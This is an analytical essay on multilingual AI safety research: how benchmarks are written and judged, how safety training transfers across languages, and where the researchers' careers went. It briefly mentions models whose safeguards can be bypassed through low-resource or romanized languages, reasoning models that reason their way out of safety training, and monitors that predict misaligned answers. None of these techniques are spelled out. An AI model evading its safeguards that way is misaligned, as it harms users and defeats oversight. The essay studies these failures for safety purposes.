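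Writing benchmark questions takes someone who knows the place as well as the language. For one benchmark in the review, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on everyday ethics, including the difference between zakat (the giving that Islam requires) and voluntary charity. The standard lists of harms leave out distortions of Pancasila, Indonesia's official philosophy, but an Indonesian benchmark covers them.

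Software can do much of the translating, but native speakers usually check it. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The translation software often confused Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct its output heavily. Some of the checking also required knowledge of local law. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a question about *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test of copyright violations, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada.

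Multilingual safety research doesn't always require native fluency. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) reused published code to study Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and checked the translations using knowledge of the related languages Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

People who contribute language skills don't always get credit as researchers. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. A team of researchers wrote 500 questions in English, and 18 native speakers and reviewers helped translate and check them. The paper has two authors, so at least 16 of those 18 people can't list it as their publication. The African laboratories that recruited patients for studies designed abroad were in a similar position.

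### Judging the answers

Researchers now often use another AI model to judge whether each answer is safe. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) found that 26 of 42 studies relied entirely on automated evaluation, 12 combined it with human judgement, and only four used human judgement alone.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had GPT-4o classify 60,000 answers, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the annotators averaged about 0.64, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.67. On this evidence, replacing the model with a second native speaker would have made the judgements only slightly more consistent.

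The government institutes found larger problems in some languages. The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A careful reader who had learned Japanese as an adult could catch that mistake, so this part of the work depends more on fluency than on a Japanese upbringing.

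The Frontier Model Forum calls native fluency "necessary but not sufficient" for writing and grading safety tests on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, because the work also requires expertise in the subject. A Hausa speaker with a biology degree would have an advantage over one without, and could also use the degree in other work.

### Training models and studying what transfers

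Training a model to behave consistently across languages requires less knowledge of any one of them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and divides their methods into three groups: improving the training data, changing what the training rewards, and altering the model's internal workings directly.

Local knowledge matters most for the data. For example, simple translations of English training data made a content filter for Singapore perform worse. Local knowledge matters less for methods that change the training objective or the model itself. One such method trains a model to represent the same request similarly in different languages, without needing sample answers in each language. Another identifies the layers of a model that matter for safety in a well-covered language and transplants them into a model built for a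 less-covered one.

Even these methods need test questions, but researchers can reuse questions that native speakers have already checked. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, tests its training method on a set of 315 questions in ten languages that native speakers checked for an earlier project.

Studies of how safety behaviour transfers between languages are closest to general alignment research. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies the neurons that help a model refuse requests in one language, then checks which of them also do so in English. This is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and much of that field is not about language.

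*Alignment Backfire* (2026) uses languages to study a general question about groups of AI agents. In its 1,584 simulations across 16 languages, the agents received instructions meant to make them behave better. The instructions made the group's behaviour worse in eight languages and better in the other eight. A clear reversal in Japanese appeared in only one of the three models tested, so it may reveal more about that model than about Japanese. Few people could read all 16 languages, so a researcher's own upbringing can't be the main qualification for such a study.

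These more general studies are less common than tests. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 86% of studies only tested models, and that 11 of 43 proposed a way to reduce the problems they found. They ran their search in May 2025, so the balance may have changed since.

### How much safety research looks beyond English?

Yong and colleagues examined nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the main language technology conferences and workshops. They searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety", then discarded 28% of the papers as irrelevant. Their yearly counts add up to 218 papers, of which 169 studied only English and 49 studied another language or several.

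They describe the language gap as growing. It did grow in absolute terms, from 6 English-only papers and 1 that looked beyond English in 2020 to 118 and 35 in 2024. But the share that looked beyond English rose from 14% to 23%. The 2020 figure comes from only seven papers, so the rise means little, but the counts don't suggest that multilingual work is growing more slowly than the rest of the field.

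English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Yong and colleagues also found that researchers rarely studied other languages individually. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

This finding depends partly on counting languages instead of papers, which gives a paper on 30 languages 30 times the weight of a paper on Nepali alone. The survey's percentages for conferences and workshops imply that roughly half of the 49 papers dealt with a single language. Single-language datasets were also the most common kind in Krasnodębska and colleagues' review, with ten examples, even though the review excluded papers on only one language.

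The survey doesn't cover machine learning conferences, so it describes language technology better than alignment research as a whole. It also can't show how many papers on other languages reviewers rejected.

### Comparison with the older niches

The entries below are judgements based on the evidence from each field.

| | Area studies | Research on race, gender and minority health | Region-based global health | Multilingual AI safety |
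|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with mainstream methods | Partial and disputed | High | High, but local scientists may do only part of the work | High for training and transfer, lower for writing questions |
| Who hires | University departments | Mostly universities | Universities and foreign-funded projects | Companies, government institutes and universities |
| Dependence on one funder | High | High in US medical research, lower elsewhere | High | Low overall, higher for some languages |
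| Age | About 80 years | At least 40 years | At least 50 years | Under 10 years |
| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Moderate, faster in epidemics | Very fast |
| Visibility of author's origin | Low | Often high | Moderate | High in single-language work, low in transfer studies |

**Methods.** Political scientists disputed the value of language fluency and fieldwork. Scholars of race and minority health mostly use the same surveys, statistics and interviews as their colleagues. Global health researchers run standard clinical trials, but local scientists may only recruit the patients, which gives them little practice in designing a study. People who only translate test questions for AI safety get just as little.

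**Employers.** Universities employed most of the area specialists and diversity scholars in the studies described earlier. In global health, foreign-funded projects also employ scientists. Multilingual safety has a wider range of employers. *IndicSafe* came from Oracle, a software company, and *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* from Cohere, which develops AI models. Lemofouet and colleagues include researchers at universities and institutes in Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa and Europe. However, these affiliations don't show that anyone was hired for a language.

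Multilingual safety work also ties people to a place less closely than global health does. A malaria trial has to be run where there are patients, but Canada's institute could evaluate Cantonese without going to Hong Kong. A speaker of a small language can therefore work for a distant employer, and an employer can hire emigrants who speak the language rather than people in the region.

**Funding.** The US government has abruptly cut off money for both area studies and African health research. It has similar power over domestic minority health research through the NIH, though sociologists and historians depend less on large grants. Companies, governments and charities all fund some multilingual safety work. The Lacuna Fund gave money to a project on hate speech in 15 African languages that involved more than 20 institutions, and Singapore's government has invested in domestic AI safety.

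Work on a single language can still depend on one funder. Mustafa and Wu note that the languages with the most native-written tests, such as Arabic and Indonesian, tend to be those in which an institution has specifically invested. No one is obliged to keep funding this work. AI companies' 2026 New Delhi commitments include multilingual testing but are not binding, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All*.

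Demand could also fall if the differences between languages shrink. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in a later joint test of AI agents, safeguards were only marginally stronger in English overall, and English did worse on some kinds of test. But the agents passed only about 40% of the tests in English, so the small gap reflects poor results in every language. Given those figures, a funder might reasonably spend the money on making agents safer in general.

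Multilingual AI safety is too young to have retired specialists whose whole careers could show whether the niche held them back. The oldest benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review dates from 2019. By contrast, American area studies expanded after the Second World War, Muyembe was investigating Ebola in 1976, and the sociology data that include dissertations on race begin in 1980.

**Speed.** Multilingual safety seems to change faster than the other three fields, though nobody has measured all four in the same way. A historian's Hausa stays useful for decades, and a study of health disparities or an HIV trial may follow people for years, although epidemics can speed up medical research, as Covid-19 did. In multilingual safety, the number of papers in Yong and colleagues' survey rose from 8 to 35 in one year, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends updating tests regularly because models may have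 seen the old questions in training. Specialists may do well in such a fast-moving field, as they did in mathematics after the Soviet collapse, but a researcher known for one benchmark will soon need another.

**Visibility.** Almost all the early American area specialists were of European descent, so readers could infer little about an author's origins from a paper on Nigeria. Readers are more likely to connect a Black scholar's identity with research on race, or a gay scholar's with research on prejudice. In global health, a paper shows where its authors work but not where they come from. In AI safety, it depends on the topic. Many readers will assume that a benchmark in Igbo has an Igbo author, but they couldn't guess the background of someone who studies the neurons a model uses for a dozen languages.

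### Portable skills or a regional label?

Multilingual safety researchers should find it easier than many area specialists to learn methods that other employers use. A Nigerian who grew up speaking Hausa doesn't have to spend years learning it, and can spend a whole safety project learning to run models, check an AI judge and analyse the results. English-language safety projects require the same skills, and Krasnodębska and colleagues observe that most research beyond English adapts methods developed for English. Researchers also share much of their code and use many of the same models, so a new employer can inspect and reuse their work without knowing the language.

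The skills may still cover only a small part of alignment. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for reducing safety to whether a model refuses a request. Someone who has built three such benchmarks may be very good at testing refusals but have no experience training a model or studying how it responds to a user's mistaken beliefs.

Readers may also treat work on languages other than English as regional, even when its methods are general. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of English-only papers never mentioned that they were about English, while every paper on another language named it. Social scientists similarly tend to name Ghana in a title but leave out Ohio. Readers may then see a study of refusals in Yoruba as a paper about Yoruba, even if they would see the same experiment in English as a paper about refusals in general.

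Researchers who care about other languages can share this attitude. Krasnodębska and her colleagues, who work at a Polish research institute, left papers that covered only one language out of their review because, they said, the methods and findings resembled those of the other papers. This is a sensible way to shorten a review, but a hiring committee that reasoned the same way would see a first safety benchmark in Igbo as a repeat of one in Swahili.

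The evidence that conferences penalise such papers is weaker. In their survey, Yong and colleagues found that 25% of papers on a single non-English language appeared in workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers. They suggest that the non-English papers face a higher barrier at prestigious conferences. But the 25% is probably only about six papers, and some authors may have chosen a workshop because its audience knew the subject.

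A regional label should do less harm to researchers who can show an employer their own code and analysis. The native speakers who translated questions for *IndicSafe* may have been just as capable of research, but an employer could hardly tell that from their translations.

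## Where have multilingual safety researchers gone next, and what do alignment employers ask for?

Of six researchers who led multilingual safety papers and whose later work is known, none now works mainly on multilingual safety. Three study AI safety more broadly, two develop or study general AI models, and one works on language technology with safety as a smaller part.

### Twelve papers and their first authors

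The six come from a list of twelve papers from 2023 to 2025 that Yong and colleagues cite in the introduction to their survey as evidence that AI models are less safe outside English. Using the whole list avoids picking people because their careers make a good story. The first authors are Yong, Deng, Wang, Al Ghanim, Yoo, He, Shen, Nigatu, Poppi, Aakanksha, Jain and Chan.

| First author | Earlier or parallel work | Latest known work |
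|---|---|---|
| Yong | Multilingual language models | Safety of reasoning models, plus some multilingual work |
| Poppi | Safety of models that handle images and text | General AI safety |
| Wang | Testing language models | Reliability and safety of models and agents |
| Yoo | Korean and multilingual language technology | The same, with some safety research |
| Deng | Sentiment analysis | Multilingual models, then reasoning |
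| Shen | How language models learn, and how to evaluate them | AI agents |

The other six count as unknown. Aakanksha's author page in the main archive of language technology research lists only the 2024 paper. Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, lists Jain as a master's student from September 2023, but the listing doesn't show what Jain did next. For this count, no one searched for the later work of Al Ghanim, He, Nigatu and Chan, so their careers may be easy to trace.

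Leaving out those four probably skews the results. Al Ghanim's paper is about Arabic typed in Latin letters, which gets past safeguards that hold in standard Arabic script. Nigatu's is about harmful YouTube videos that people come across when searching in languages such as Amharic. Only these two of the twelve papers name a particular language in their titles, and a researcher's own language would probably help most with work like this. The six known careers are therefore better evidence of where researchers go after multilingual safety work in general than of where they go after work tied to their origins.

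### The three in general safety

Yong comes closest to having moved from regional expertise into alignment. After starting a doctorate at Brown in 2021, Yong worked on language models for low-resource languages, which have little training data. According to the news page on Yong's website, Yong took a role at Cohere in September 2023, testing a multilingual model called Aya for unsafe behaviour. A month later, Yong's paper on using low-resource languages to get past GPT-4's safeguards won a workshop prize. By summer 2024, Yong was an intern at Meta, working on speech models for many languages and a separate multilingual safety project.

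Yong's papers from 2025 include general alignment research. One studies whether a monitor can predict, before a reasoning model finishes thinking, that its answer will be misaligned. Another describes models that, after harmless training in reasoning, reason their way out of their safety training. Both appear in *Zheng Xin Yong*, an online bibliography that may mix up people with similar names, but they match the interests on Yong's own site.

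It is less clear whether this work has led to a job. On a personal site that seems to date from 2025, Yong mentions looking for full-time research roles in industry. Yong also led the multilingual survey that year, so could just as well be counted as having stayed in multilingual safety. That would leave only two of the six in general safety.

Those two hardly needed multilingual work to enter the field. Poppi began a doctorate on responsible AI for images and text in 2021, and spent six months at Meta in 2024 working on the safety of multilingual models. In June 2025 Poppi became a postdoctoral researcher at MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi. Poppi's listed topics there include scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Poppi's newer papers cover forged watermarks and the safety of image generators.

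Wang's multilingual test is also one chapter of a wider project, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which is apparently Wang's doctoral thesis and covers models' correctness, fairness and toxic output. Wang's page now lists interests in the safety of models and agents used in medicine, psychology and programming. The page calls Wang a doctoral student but also says Wang has received the degree, so it isn't a reliable source for Wang's current job.

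### The three who went elsewhere

Shen moved furthest from both languages and safety. *Selected Publications* on Shen's website lists three first-author papers at major machine learning and language technology conferences in 2024. One was about multilingual safety, and another was about how models learn from examples in a prompt. The third was about a general alignment problem, inconsistency in the reward models that developers use to train AI systems on human preferences. Shen went on to ByteDance and then to Microsoft's superintelligence team, to work on models that act as agents.

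Microsoft evidently didn't see Shen as limited to language work. But Shen's case is a weak test of typecasting, because Shen also had two general papers from the same year. Whether the move counts as mobility also depends on how widely one defines the field, since Shen moved freely within AI but may have left AI safety.

Deng has changed subject several times. The publication list on dblp, *Yue Deng 0010*, begins in 2023 with work on sentiment analysis, which identifies the opinions in a text. The multilingual safety paper followed that October, and a paper on planting misinformation in search systems followed in 2024. Deng also helped develop language models for Southeast Asia. By 2025 the listed papers were on mathematical reasoning, and another bibliography, *Yue Deng*, includes an October paper on whether reasoning models benefit from reflecting on their first answer.

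Yoo, a doctoral student at KAIST in South Korea, has stayed in language research throughout. Her October 2025 research statement, *Developing Language Models and Resources for Communication across Diverse Languages and Cultures*, cites 22 of her works. She describes two as AI safety benchmarks, and the rest range from Korean social bias to historical documents and tools for teaching English. As a postdoc, she plans to develop multilingual models further, with safety as one of several aims. Nothing in the statement suggests that she has tried to leave language research and failed.

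### How far the counts can be trusted

The careers of six of the twelve researchers are unknown, so the number who moved into general safety could be anywhere from three (a quarter) to nine (three quarters). Most of the evidence also stops in 2025, and people may have changed jobs since.

The list favours people who had already succeeded, because other researchers cited their papers. A researcher who wrote one multilingual safety paper that nobody noticed, then gave up, would not be on it. The list also favours the survey's authors and their collaborators. Three of the twelve papers, including Poppi's and Aakanksha's, have at least one of the survey's five authors as a co-author.

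None of the six resembles Faruna, the engineer in Abuja who entered the field through Nigerian languages. They did their research at universities in the United States, Italy, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, and several had worked at large technology companies before finishing their studies. The six include no one who only translated or graded test questions, because people in those roles seldom become first authors.

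The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Yong and colleagues have published their classification of the papers they surveyed, so someone could compare the later careers of first authors on the 169 English-only papers with those of first authors on the 49 others.

Even that study could detect only a large difference. Suppose that half of each group ended up in general safety, and that every paper had a different first author. The margin of error on the gap between the groups would be:

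1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 49 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 169) ≈ 0.16

That is 16 percentage points either way. The study would also need to record each author's earlier publications, or the success of people like Poppi, who were already in safety, would be wrongly attributed to multilingual work.

### Which jobs mention languages

In these careers, the job descriptions that mentioned languages were mostly for short-term posts. Yong and Poppi both worked on multilingual safety at Meta as temporary researchers. Kumar, the second author of Jain's paper, spent the summer of 2024 at Scale AI, which supplies training data, working on multilingual mathematics and the safety of agents. Kumar is now a machine learning engineer at Apple. Neither that job title nor Shen's description of the Microsoft job mentions a language.

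This could mean that a language helps people get a first post but matters less later. It could also just be that companies often give interns a narrow project, whatever their background.

Meta gave an internship project on multilingual safety to Poppi, whose doctorate was about images and text and who lists only Italian, English and French as languages. A Hausa speaker who applies for such a project may therefore be competing with safety researchers who have no special knowledge of languages.

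Longer-term posts for language specialists do exist. In June 2026 Cohere advertised a full-time research and engineering job, *Member of Technical Staff, Multilingual* (2026), at $175,000 to $380,000 a year. At that salary, the company clearly doesn't regard multilingual work as junior. But the job is not necessarily in safety, because the advert describes everyone at Cohere as responsible for making its models more capable and more valuable to customers.

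Perhaps few companies need multilingual safety specialists. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and attack testing in several languages. For Llama 3, Meta reported attack tests in eight languages. These figures don't suggest that most companies had a multilingual safety team, though they date from 2025 and some developers may do this work without reporting it.

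Zhang, who is not on the list of twelve, moved from regional work to general safety. After a doctorate in statistics at Cornell, Zhang developed speech and text models for local use at a government research institute in Singapore. Zhang then tested and developed "robust and aligned AI systems" at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and now works on safety at Lila Sciences, which applies AI to scientific research. This shows that the move is possible, but Zhang's statistical training may have mattered more than any regional expertise.

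### What a multilingual record can offer an alignment employer

Job histories show what employers accepted, which may differ from what they formally require. They don't show which skills, test tasks, references or visas alignment fellowships and government institutes asked for in 2026. Cohere's advert doesn't either, because it was for a multilingual role. We can still use the job histories to judge which parts of a multilingual record would make sense to an employer with no interest in languages.

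Experiments on training are the easiest to carry over. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) trained models on examples of helpful and harmless answers, in languages with a lot of training data and in languages with little. Training in the data-rich languages made models safer, but training in the others barely helped. The paper concluded that the problem starts earlier, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. An alignment team could judge this work without reading any of the languages.

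Interpretability research should carry over for the same reason. Yong used it to study why training a model to be less toxic in one language also makes it less toxic in others. Yong and colleagues recommend more of this research, along with methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. They also cite an argument that researchers who look beyond accuracy tend to pursue only one of safety, interpretability and multilingual work. If so, someone who can do all three should stand out.

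Test questions tied to one culture are harder to present as general research, though Yoo has done it. She and her colleagues found that translating an English test of social bias into Korean missed cultural differences, so they developed a procedure for adapting it. According to Yoo, eight later projects used the procedure to make versions in 15 languages. She can therefore show employers a method that researchers elsewhere have adopted, as well as a Korean test.

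Fluency alone offers such an employer the least, and it may be less scarce than it seems, even for multilingual work. In a 2023 study, Yoo and colleagues found that people still learning a language could label text reliably with dictionaries and translations. Native speakers probably keep an advantage in harder tasks, such as writing a convincing dangerous request.

Contacts may matter as much as skills. Yong was the second author of Poppi's paper, and both had worked at Meta. Shen worked at Johns Hopkins with two established researchers, Daniel Khashabi and Philipp Koehn, who co-authored the multilingual safety paper. A native speaker who checks translations for a distant team may never get to know anyone who could write a reference about their research.

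Location can rule out an otherwise qualified applicant. Cohere listed its multilingual job in Toronto, Montreal, New York, London and Paris, all in rich countries. An applicant in Abuja would probably have to emigrate, even though knowing African languages might be an advantage in the job.
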